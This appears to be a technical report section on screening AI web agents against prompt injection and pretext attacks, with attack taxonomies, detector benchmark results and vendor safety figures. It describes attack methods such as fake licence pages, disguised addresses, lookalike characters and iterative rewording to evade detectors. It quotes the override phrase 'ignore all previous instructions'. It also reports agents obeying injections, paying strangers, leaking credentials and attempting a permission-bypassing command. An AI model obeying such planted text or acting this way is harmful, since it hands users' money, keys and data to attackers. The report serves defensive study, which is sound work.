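| Obtain a credential | The user must verify an account or installation | Documentation on setting an API key | Will the secret go only to the service that issued it? |
| Obtain an unneeded sign-in or grant of access | The agent must log in or allow something to continue | A site that shows prices only to members, or an online course that uses the camera | Can the agent finish the user's task without it? |
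| Obtain a payment | A fee or licence will remove an obstacle | A real shop or software vendor | Has the user agreed to pay this recipient this amount? |
| Get code installed or run | A package or command will fix an error | A genuine installation guide | Does the code come from the publisher the user meant to rely on, and does the task need it? |
| Send private data out | A compliance check or support request needs the details | A bug-report form or job application | Would the user expect this recipient to get this data? |
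| Pose as the official source | The page is "verified" or "authoritative" | A company's own website, or an authorised reseller | Does a source outside the page author's control confirm the address? |
| Alter memory or settings | The agent should remember a provider or adopt a new policy | A help page about settings, or a project's guidelines for contributors | Did the user want a change that outlasts this task? |
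| Destroy data or block work | Files need cleaning up, or the content is off limits | An uninstall guide, or a copyright notice | Did the user ask to remove this item, or does the notice cover only the site's own content? |
| Phish the user through the answer | The user's account has a problem | A real security notice with a link | Does the link lead to the organisation the answer names? |

One attack can combine several aims. The invented quillparse page asks for a credential, has the agent run a command and sends the key out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues label 22% of their injections as multi-stage chains. A screen can stop such an attack by blocking one necessary step, even if it does not recognise the others.

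The last two rows include attacks that may never lead to a suspicious tool call. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes a site with a fake code that imitates a model provider's refusal command. If the code works, the agent stops, and the user may blame the product. Google notes that even a site owner's harmless instruction to add context to AI summaries could be adapted to add false information or redirect readers.

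Most of the separating questions are versions of four simpler ones: who is asking, whose secret it is, where it would go, and whether the user's task needs it. "Secret" here also stands for money, private data and control of an account. The answers come from different places:

- **Who is asking** depends on the page's address and on who wrote that part of the page. A comment on GitHub does not come from GitHub.
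- **Whose secret it is** depends on who issued the credential and who may use it. An API key on a developer's laptop may belong to an employer.
- **Where it would go** depends on the planned action, including the site that would receive a form or a web request.
- **Whether the task needs it** depends on what the user asked for.

An action that passes one check can still fail another. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that emails the person its user chose, but adds a phishing advert because an attacker told it to. A rule about permitted recipients would pass the message, so a screen has to check the content separately.

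### Three worked verdicts

In each of these three cases, a page requests something valuable. In the first, a developer asks an agent to add maps to an app, and the mapping service's documentation tells readers to set an API key. In the second, a developer asks an agent to fix an error, and the agent finds the $3 licence page that Zscaler reported. In the third, a user asks an agent to check whether a payment has cleared, and the agent reaches the bank's real login page.

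| | API key documentation | Licence page | Bank login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The mapping service, on its own domain | A site with no connection to the real package's publisher | The bank, at the address in the user's records |
| Whose secret or money is it? | The user's key for that service | The user's money | The user's bank password |
| Where would it go? | A local settings file, then the mapping service | A stranger's payment account | The bank |
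| Does the task need it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Verdict** | **Allow** | **Block** | **Allow** |

In the API key case, the screen should distinguish between setting a key and sending it. Writing a key into a local file sends nothing to the author of the documentation. The key leaves the computer only when the app contacts a server, so the screen should check which server the sample code contacts. In zansara's demonstration, that server was the attacker's, so the right verdict would be to block the request, even though the instructions look much like legitimate ones. The screen should also check that the agent uses the mapping key and not another key it found in the project folder.

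A screening model could wrongly accept the licence page's account of what the task needs. According to the page, a missing licence causes the error, so paying $3 appears to be part of the repair. An attacker who also controlled the package could make this true by having the software fail until someone paid. The payment would then be necessary, but only because of the attacker, so the model would have to judge the request by who is making it. The agent should use the genuine package or report the problem.

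A real software vendor could charge the same price for a licence. The screen should then have the agent ask the user before paying, because a user who lets an agent fix an error has not necessarily authorised it to spend money. In Zscaler's test, the instructions told the agent to browse, read documentation and provide "actionable guidance". Four models paid even though the instructions did not mention a purchase.

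The bank login is the easiest page to block by mistake. It has a password field, warnings about account security and perhaps a request for a one-time code, which also appear on phishing pages. The screen should allow the login because the address matches a record that the page's author does not control. If the agent had found the page through a search and had no record of the bank's address, the screen should pause the login until the agent confirms the address or asks the user.

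Permission to log in also covers only what the task requires. The user wanted to check one payment, so adding a new payee after login would need a separate decision, even on the bank's own page.

### What the page cannot settle

As the bank example shows, some cases cannot be decided from the page's text, because an attacker can copy the login page exactly. A screen that receives only the page gets the same input from the genuine page and the copy, so it must return the same verdict for both. It can allow both and miss the theft, or block both and stop the user from banking. If one login page in 1,000 were a copy, blocking both would stop 999 honest logins for each theft prevented. More training cannot solve this, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two pages apart.

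Adding the user's task removes one source of confusion. *WARD* (2026), a study of guard models for web agents, defines the screen as

*G*(*I*, *x*ₜ) → {0, 1}

where *I* is the user's instruction and *x*ₜ is the page at step *t*, as both a screenshot and HTML code. The output is one of two verdicts, attack or no attack. Such a screen can allow the bank's login page when the user wants to check a payment and block it when the user only wants to compare hotel prices. It still cannot tell the bank from a perfect copy on the same task, unless something in the HTML reveals the false address. The screen therefore needs the page's address, and a trusted record to compare it with, as well as the task.

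Wang and colleagues add the agent's planned action and a set of written rules:

*D* = *M*(*C*\*, *I*, *a*ₜ, *R*)

Here *M* is a language model acting as the monitor, *a*ₜ is the action, *R* is the list of rules, and *C*\* is the part of the outside text that most influenced the action. The system finds *C*\* by measuring which passages a model attended to most when producing the action, so the monitor reads a few short extracts instead of the agent's whole history. One rule defines an injection as text that gives the agent direct instructions and takes control away from the original task. Another exempts harmless instructions that the task needs; otherwise, a strict monitor could flag every installation guide.

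In one example, a user asks an agent to find an electricity bill and pay it. Text in the retrieved material tells the agent to first send 20 to a different account for "consulting services". The user's task involves a payment, so a screen that checked only the type of action might let this transfer through. The monitor flagged the text because the user had not authorised the transfer, and it did so while the agent was still looking up a date, before any money was at risk.

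A screening model that sees the user's task can also fail in new ways. Wang and colleagues suggest an optional rule that treats anything from a source the user named as harmless. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in it would not count as an injection. This would prevent many needless interruptions, since people often do want an assistant to act on a colleague's message. But someone may have taken over Alice's account, or may be using her name from another address, as the fake team lead Dan did in Varonis' test. Trusting all of a vendor's documentation would similarly have let through the abandoned package names that Pandex found. A narrower rule would accept Alice's email as a source of tasks but still check any payment, credential or new recipient in it.

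A vague task makes it hard for the screening model to judge whether a request fits. "Deal with my inbox" could cover almost anything requested in a message, whereas "list today's unread messages" covers no sign-ins or payments. Attackers can also guess common tasks and write requests to fit them, which was the most effective pretext in AgentBait. Checking the fit between request and task (γ in that study) is therefore weakest against the most effective attacks, so the screen has to rely more on who is making the request and where the data would go.

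The screen may also receive an incomplete version of the task. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to shorten long instructions before passing them to the monitor. If a summary turned "find a hotel but don't book anything" into "find a hotel", a booking would look more reasonable than it should. Sharing the task also reduces the user's privacy. An outside company that runs a page-only screen learns which pages an agent visits, but if the screen also receives the task, the company learns what the user wants, which may include a medical question or an unannounced business deal.

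An attack needs both a source and a sink, two terms OpenAI borrows from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A screen can therefore let the agent read a doubtful page and wait to give a verdict until the agent tries to pay, install or send something. Waiting does not protect a user who acts on a false answer, so the screen should also check links and contacts in the answer.

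### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a harmless item that closely resembles an attack. Security articles are one example, because they quote malicious instructions word for word. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text, without hard negatives, may look accurate while blocking many realistic, harmless messages that contain trigger words.

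Harmless pages that look like attacks are common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues began with about 1.09 million distinct pages that an earlier classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. Three newer models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept only the 5.3% that received at least four of the six votes. This strict rule will have removed some real attacks, but most of the discarded pages were probably harmless.

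Khodayari and colleagues count a passage as an injection if it works as an instruction to an automated system, but not if it only describes, quotes or explains such an instruction. About half of their 31,206 matches passed this test. The test works well for counting injections, but it gives an odd result on Unit 42's article. It excludes the attacks quoted there and counts the opening notice to AI agents, even though obeying that notice would protect the user.

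A screen also can't exempt every page that looks like a security article, because an attacker could put a working instruction in a fake tutorial. Judging reading and acting separately is safer. The screen should let an agent summarise an article that quotes a command for deleting files, but stop it from running the command.

Other hard negatives contain ordinary instructions or warnings rather than quoted attacks. Installation guides tell readers to run commands, banks warn customers about suspicious logins, and almost every website has buttons and help text that tell visitors what to do. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, even strong general models wrongly flagged many such pages. To teach detectors the difference, the researchers made a clean copy of each attacked page, identical except for the injection and linked to the same user task. A detector trained on these pairs can't succeed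 by learning that malicious pages tend to be about cryptocurrency or have poor layouts. *WAInjectBench* took a looser approach, matching malicious comments with ordinary comments from Reddit and GitLab, and malicious emails with ordinary emails.

For screening credentials and payments, useful pairs of training examples would differ in a single fact that changes the verdict. One page could contain instructions to store a key locally, and the other could contain instructions to send the same key to an unrelated server. Another pair could use the same genuine login page but give the agent a different task in each example. Pairs that differ only in an injected passage teach a detector to find the passage, which would not help it detect a pretext.

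### Aims and phrases

Particular phrases are an unreliable sign of an attack because the same phrase can introduce a request for a poem or a request for a password. About 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to replace the model's current task, often with some version of "ignore all previous instructions". The share is high partly because the researchers searched for such phrases. These injections included pranks, copyright notices, traps for bots and attempted thefts, and the researchers describe them as more diverse in intent than in form.

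The same aim can also take many forms. In *BrowseSafe++*, "ignore previous" is the main type of attack on only 11% of the pages, and in 24% of cases the injection shares no language with the page around it. Attackers also insert invisible characters or swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, which can defeat a filter that searches for exact words.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much more often injections succeed when they are revised without changing the attacker's goal. After each failure, a program changed the injection's wording, format or position, for up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. After revision, the rates ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Kimi K2. These rates are for agents, not screens, but a screen that recognised only the original wording would also be vulnerable to revised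 injections. A check on where money or data would go would not depend on the wording.

A screening model cannot observe an author's intentions, so "intent" here has to mean the effect of doing what the page requests. The hidden text about sending $5,000 through PayPal may be an attempted theft or a joke. If the user never agreed to the payment, the screening model should block it either way.

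## Tests of screening models

A screening model can miss an attack or block something harmless. Some studies count only the misses. Others count both errors, but about half the items in their test sets are malicious, which makes a screen look more useful than it would be on ordinary search results. No test covers all nine of the attackers' aims listed earlier, and most page detectors look only for instructions to a model.

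### Addresses

Before an agent opens a page, a screening model may have only the address to judge. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge addresses, using 61,845 disguised malicious ones. The sites came from public blocklists of phishing, malware and fraud. The disguises suited ten everyday tasks, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather.

Every web address contains a registered domain, such as example.com, which identifies its owner. The owner can put almost any text before the domain, as a subdomain, or after it, as the path to a page. Kong and colleagues changed only the subdomain and path. They gave each model a short message recommending the resulting link, along with a warning about possible attacks, and recorded whether the model accepted it.

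The 12 models accepted between 32.9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 99.9% (Mixtral 8x7B) of the addresses. GPT-4o accepted about 38%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 90%. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the test doesn't show how current models would perform.

When a model accepted no more than 10% of the addresses for a task, the researchers revised the disguises and reported the improved results, so the lower acceptance rates partly reflect these revisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average acceptance rate was only about 14% before the revisions.

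Persuasive text in the address, such as a claim that the site is a popular service, worked 71.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for imitating a well-known domain. Kong and colleagues suggest that models learn the genuine domains in training and sometimes detect one in an unusual place, whereas persuasive text doesn't conflict with anything they have learned. Models were also most likely to accept weather sites, and less likely to accept parcel and food delivery sites, which involve payments or personal details.

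Neither disguise would affect a simple program that extracts the registered domain and looks it up. The test sites were all on public blocklists, so an up-to-date lookup could have caught them. The study doesn't separately test new domains that nobody has reported, where a model's judgement would matter more.

Kong and colleagues also built a guard called URLGuard by training a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 280 labelled addresses, half of them harmless. The malicious examples all came from the online shopping task. On the other nine tasks, URLGuard accepted an average of 81 percentage points fewer malicious addresses than the same model without this training. It accepted almost none in four of those tasks, but 61% in music recommendations and 70% in weather.

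The evaluation contained no harmless addresses, so it didn't measure how often URLGuard would block ordinary sites. A screen that rejected every address would have scored better than URLGuard did with its 81-point reduction.

### Page text

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has published a page detector called BrowseSafe and a benchmark of 14,719 web pages for testing such detectors. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (*BrowseSafe*, 2025) built the pages from templates and anonymised text from real sites, then added injections to some of them. Both the attacked and the harmless pages contain distractors, which are legitimate features that resemble hiding places for an attack, such as hidden form fields or off-screen text for screen readers. Without distractors, a detector could do well just by learning that attacked pages contain hidden text.

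The researchers scored more than 20 models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks a model catches and the share of harmless pages it lets through. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of attack | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asks for the agent's standing instructions | 85.0% |
| Puts instructions in a link's address | 84.1% |
| Uses a language other than English | 76.0% |
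| **Wording of the attack** | |
| Explicit command | 84.9% |
| Request framed as a normal procedure | 77.1% |
| Text that blends in with the page | 74.6% |

Detectors also found injections more easily in hidden parts of a page than in visible paragraphs, so they did worst on attacks that resembled ordinary writing.

Average accuracy was 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three. Adding more distractors changed it little. Real websites commonly have distractors, so the lower figure is the better guide to accuracy in normal use.

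Small general-purpose detectors did badly on these pages. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2, a free detector from Meta, caught only 21% and 22% of attacks, although about 98% of their alarms were correct. GPT-5 caught about 80% of attacks, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering. However, Claude took 23 seconds or more per page and refused to classify over 600 of the 3,680 test pages. The researchers counted those refusals as alarms.

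BrowseSafe, a mid-sized open model, caught 84% of the malicious pages and took under a second per page. The researchers trained it on pages similar to those in the test, and they acknowledge that most of the other models would match it after the same training. They say its alarm threshold gives a 1% false positive rate, but its published scores imply about 1.7% on the test pages.

The researchers withheld some material from training to test how well the detector handled unfamiliar cases. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. F1 was normally 0.905, compared with 0.935 on unseen websites, 0.863 on unseen types of attack and 0.788 when the injection was in a new part of the page.

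In use, BrowseSafe splits a long page into segments and blocks the whole page if it flags any of them. This can make false alarms more common. If each of ten segments had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page would have an almost 10% chance of being wrongly blocked.

### Newer detectors on real injections

*BrowseSafe++*, the collection of mostly real injections described earlier, succeeds this benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave 16 current and older models a written policy and asked them to classify each page. They also trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on their paired pages. The table shows selected results for HTML pages. The catch rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rates, using the fact that about half the pages contained an injection.

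| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

Most of the large models caught nearly every attack but also flagged many harmless pages, even though the policy was to prefer "safe" unless a page was clearly malicious. Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard avoided most of this trade-off and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading commercial models.

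The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, which was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the other models had only the written policy. Its results also depend on the page format. On pages converted to Markdown, a simple text format, it caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless pages. When Chen and colleagues used it to protect an agent that read Markdown, the agent completed 91.2% of tasks on clean pages, down from 97.9% without it.

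The study's results also support running detection as a separate step. While carrying out tasks, the 15 models followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the injection when its only job was to classify the page.

Attacks also change over time. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections by type, position on the page and goal, and counted 481 combinations by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the total was 614, so a detector's training data would lack some of these combinations if it came only from 2025.

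### Results on other test sets

A detector's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 open detectors, including several released in 2026, on three test sets. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents that work with calendars, bank transactions and customer records. The third, BIPIA, has emails, tables and programming questions. For each set, Liu chose each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless items, then measured how many attacks it caught.

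| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
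| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

Of the 15 screening models, PIGuard was the best on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its public training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The data also includes most of the attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's text did not help it detect that attack inside a tool's output.

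False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless output on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. PIGuard flagged one harmless message, a password change confirmation, with complete confidence. A developer can easily measure the false alarm rate by running a detector on an agent's normal traffic.

Liu also gave two general models the user's request along with each tool output. The models caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did. Adding the request to Sheltron's input, a use its developers had not documented, made it perform worse. A detector may need training to make use of the request.

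Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender look like the strongest open models for agents that read structured records. The test sets contain few full web pages, so the ranking might differ for a search agent. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half the attacks on both of Liu's agent benchmarks but fewer than a quarter on BrowseSafe's pages. Its larger version caught only 2% in one test in *WebAgentGuard* (2026).

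Hard negatives can make a detector miss nearly every attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, an existing detector, on a set designed around hard negatives. LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

Some newer detectors raise few false alarms in ordinary browsing. *WARD* tested guard models alongside a GPT-4o agent for 7,605 steps on 802 tasks. The paper's own guard wrongly flagged about 0.25% of steps, compared with 7% and 13% for two versions of WebAgentGuard. At nine or ten steps per task, if false alarms occur independently at each step, a 7% rate would interrupt about half of all tasks and a 0.25% rate about one in 40.

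### Planned actions

SUPERVISOR, Wu and colleagues' defence against AgentBait, uses a second language model to make two checks on what the agent is about to do. It sits between the model that plans an action and the software that carries it out.

The environment check compares the page with information the agent already has. If the user wants to reply to hr@company.com, SUPERVISOR records that address at the start. Before the agent submits a reply, SUPERVISOR reads the relevant part of the page and checks that the recipient is not a variant such as hrs@company.com.

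The intention check compares the action with the user's request. At the start of the task, SUPERVISOR works out which types of action the task needs and how sensitive the information may be, using these levels:

| Level | Type of action | Sensitivity of what the agent enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Browsing and moving between pages | General text, such as a search term |
| 1 | Risky clicks, such as a download or authorisation | Personal information, such as a phone number |
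| 2 | Changing or submitting content | Sensitive identifiers, such as financial credentials |

A task to register for a course might allow the agent to submit personal information. If the agent then tried to enter a card number in a popup, SUPERVISOR would block it because the input would exceed the sensitivity limit, even though the action type would be acceptable. The second model also has to determine what a click does, because many agents record clicks on downloads and ordinary links as the same kind of action.

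SUPERVISOR reduced AgentBait's success rate by an average of 78.1% across five agent frameworks. This is a relative reduction, so an attack that had worked 67.5% of the time would still work about 15% of the time. In a smaller test with seven models inside SUPERVISOR, 16.6% to 18.2% of attacks succeeded, so a stronger model made little difference. The framework mattered more, with attacks succeeding an average of 9% of the time on SeeAct and 26% on Browser Use.

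AGrail, an earlier tool that also checks actions, achieved a 63.9% reduction. Written safety instructions had the smallest effect, unlike 1Password's much longer guide in the SCAM benchmark.

SUPERVISOR added 7.7% to the time agents took. On 500 harmless tasks, the average completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0% with SUPERVISOR and to 72.4% with AGrail. SeeAct had the largest drop with SUPERVISOR, 4.2 percentage points. The tasks came from a general browsing benchmark, so they may include few of the logins and payments where false alarms are most likely. The completion rate also doesn't measure false alarms directly, since an agent may finish a task another way after SUPERVISOR blocks a step.

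Some attacks still got through, as in the LoginTrap defence tests, and Wu and colleagues examined 50 of them. SUPERVISOR sometimes overlooked a contradiction on a page with a lot of text. It also inferred the wrong limits from vague requests, such as "complete the form", and misjudged some information, such as an office address that it treated as general text.

The test favored SUPERVISOR in some ways. SUPERVISOR's two checks correspond to the two measures Wu and colleagues used to construct the attacks, and the agent often had a fact that exposed the deception. In one job application, the background information said the employer required no sensitive data, which contradicted a request for an ID number. A real user would rarely supply such a fact. But the researchers turned off SUPERVISOR's optional link-safety check because the pages were on a local server. On the web, this check might catch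 more attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the pages in a typical benchmark are malicious, but very few search results are. The WebSec Benchmark's total exposures divided by its total results is roughly 0.36%. At that rate, 10,000 search results would include 36 malicious ones and 9,964 harmless ones.

Now suppose a screen catches 90% of malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular product. The screen raises about 132 alarms, of which about 32 are real and 100 are false, and it misses about four attacks. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

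*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of results that are malicious, *c* is the share of attacks the screen catches and *f* is its false positive rate.

| Screen | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 32 | 100 | 25% | 4 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 32 | 10 | 76% | 4 |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 14.3% (GPT-6 Astra's rates on *BrowseSafe++*) | 35 | 1,427 | 2% | 1 |

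Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would remove 90 false alarms without missing any more attacks, while raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find only three more attacks. Those three may still be worth finding, because a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm. But users who see three false alarms for every real attack flagged may start approving everything.

On BrowseSafe's own benchmark, 97.8% of its alarms were real. If it still caught 84% of attacks and kept its implied false positive rate of 1.7% on these search results, only about 15% of its alarms would be real, because attacks are much rarer here than in the benchmark.

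A second check can reduce false alarms without adding much cost. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model. Suppose a second model reviews all 132 alarms in the example, confirming 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. About 39 alarms would remain, 29 of them real, and missed attacks would rise from four to seven. At the prices Chen and colleagues report, a leading commercial model would cost between $2.50 and $24 to review 132 pages, compared with $190 to $1,806 for all 10,000.

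The best response to an alarm depends on what the agent would lose by blocking the page. If a search returns ten results, the agent can usually skip a suspicious one and read another, but blocking the only page where a user can pay a bill stops the task. A developer can therefore set a stricter threshold for search results than for a site the user has named.

### The case against imperfect filters

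Detection scores fall when attackers adapt to a detector they know. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison therefore calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". An attacker can keep looking for the 1% that gets through, and needs only one success to steal private data.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that even very small failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software.

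Willison was responding to a post by Google's security team, which agreed that no single defence is likely to solve the problem. The team proposed combining automated attack tests, monitoring and imperfect filters with standard security engineering. Willison accepts that a complete solution looks unlikely, but doubts that imperfect filters are enough for responsible deployment.

One argument for filters is that they make attacks take more effort. Chen and colleagues ran their program for revising injections against one agent, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard. Adding the detector raised the average number of attempts per task from 10 to 17 and lowered the program's success rate from 94% to 84% of tasks. This is a modest improvement against a persistent attacker, and extra attempts take little effort for someone who can test privately. BrowseSafe is free to download, so an attacker can try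 a page against it without alerting anyone.

Filters work better against people who reuse old attacks, as most attackers who place injections on the public web seem to do. In the same experiment, BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. Blocking copied attacks also leaves fewer incidents for people to investigate.

The stronger reply is that a missed attack does harm only if the agent can do what the attacker wants. The limits described earlier, such as browsing without logged-in sessions or having the user approve every new payment recipient, still protect the user when a filter fails. Liu also recommends combining a detector with limits built into the agent's system. Willison's objection is therefore strongest when only a filter protects a valuable account from a stranger's page.

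Several layers of defence help only if they fail in different ways. If a page detector misses 1% of attacks and a separate limit on actions stops 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 succeeds, provided the two fail independently. But if the same language model checks both the page and the action, a convincing pretext may get past both checks. A fixed list of payment recipients doesn't have this weakness, because text on the page can't change the list.

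## What developers report about deployed safeguards

Companies that sell web agents train them to resist attacks, screen for attacks separately, and limit what the agents can do. Anthropic publishes detailed results for its combination of these safeguards, including attack success rates with and without screening. These tests cover prompt injections, so they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work against fake login pages and other pretexts.

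### What each company screens

Anthropic describes two screens in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model. The first is a set of detectors, called probes, that inspect tool results, such as a downloaded page, before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The second is a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, including actions in a browser. Together they form auto mode, the default permission setting in Claude Code. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, runs the probes even with auto mode off.

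Anthropic's description does not specify whether the product deletes flagged text, warns the model or asks the user. The second screen's effect is clearer, because a blocked call does not run. In one internal case, auto mode blocked a command from Fable 5.1 that would have used a Google Calendar connection with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both screens, the probes and the classifier, independently. The two inspect different things, but a fake login page might pass both, because the probes check for injected instructions and the classifier may classify signing in as an ordinary step.

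*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes several kinds of defence for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software. Fixed rules clean up web addresses, restrict which tools the agent can use in sequence and make it ask for confirmation. Google can change these rules quickly when a new attack appears. Its trained detectors take longer to update, so Google generates variants of each new attack and retrains the detectors on them. It also uses language models with written instructions as a defence, and trains Gemini itself to ignore injected commands. Google measures each defence by simulating attacks with and without it, but Gavish gives no success rates.

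OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser and a terminal with limited network access. Both restrict what a deceived agent can do, even when the attack goes unrecognised. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't show how often either model fails.

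Perplexity's page detector, BrowseSafe, responds to an alarm by blocking the whole page. Microsoft separates untrusted text from instructions with a technique called spotlighting and also uses a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Attack success rates for Claude

The table gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 followed in November. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, supplied the attack program for the coding and desktop tests and ran the mixed benchmark. Anthropic ran the browser test.

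| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection screens | Success with injection screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None, with auto mode |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, older attack program | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 scenarios, with probes |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attack program | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios, with probes |
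| Operating a desktop, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios, with probes |
| Mixed benchmark, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |

The browser result is the most relevant to web agents and the most encouraging. No injection worked in any of the 110 scenarios, which Anthropic chose so that the model always encountered the attack. Software checked whether each injection had worked. At 95% confidence, the result is still compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

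That test also used a fixed set of attacks. Testers developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on the newer models. Nobody revised a page after auto mode blocked it, whereas Guardio revised its pages when testing Comet. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

In the stronger coding test, the attack program trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Probes cut its success rate by more than three quarters, but over repeated attempts it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically powerful, since a real one would not know the exact deployment and would risk detection with every attempt. That objection is weaker for a browser that anyone can install and test privately.

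Another safeguard may have made some of these attacks easier. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology, the product passes it to an older model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was about 12% when an older model took over and about 1% otherwise. Nearly all of the 21 successes were against Opus 4.8. Testers had written the attacks for its predecessor, which may explain part of the gap.

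None of these tests gives a separate rate for credential theft. In the mixed benchmark, it could count as theft of private data or compromise of a system. The other two attack goals are destruction of data and unwanted payments. Anthropic does not list the attack goals in the browser test, but reports that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario.

Resistance to injections also doesn't reliably predict how a model handles a fake login page. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust model in Anthropic's browser test without screening, with an attack success rate of 0.28%. Yet in *CredLeakBench*, it leaked credentials in nearly a third of phishing cases when asked to sign in without guidance.

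Published comparisons for newer models are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface. Developers who choose a small model to save money on reading web pages may therefore give up some protection.

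### Why the rates cannot be ranked across companies

Fable 5.1's rates range from zero to 56.87% within one document. The same model would look far safer if its developer published only the browser test than if it published only the coding test.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, so the single-attempt rate alone isn't enough to calculate the 200-attempt rate.

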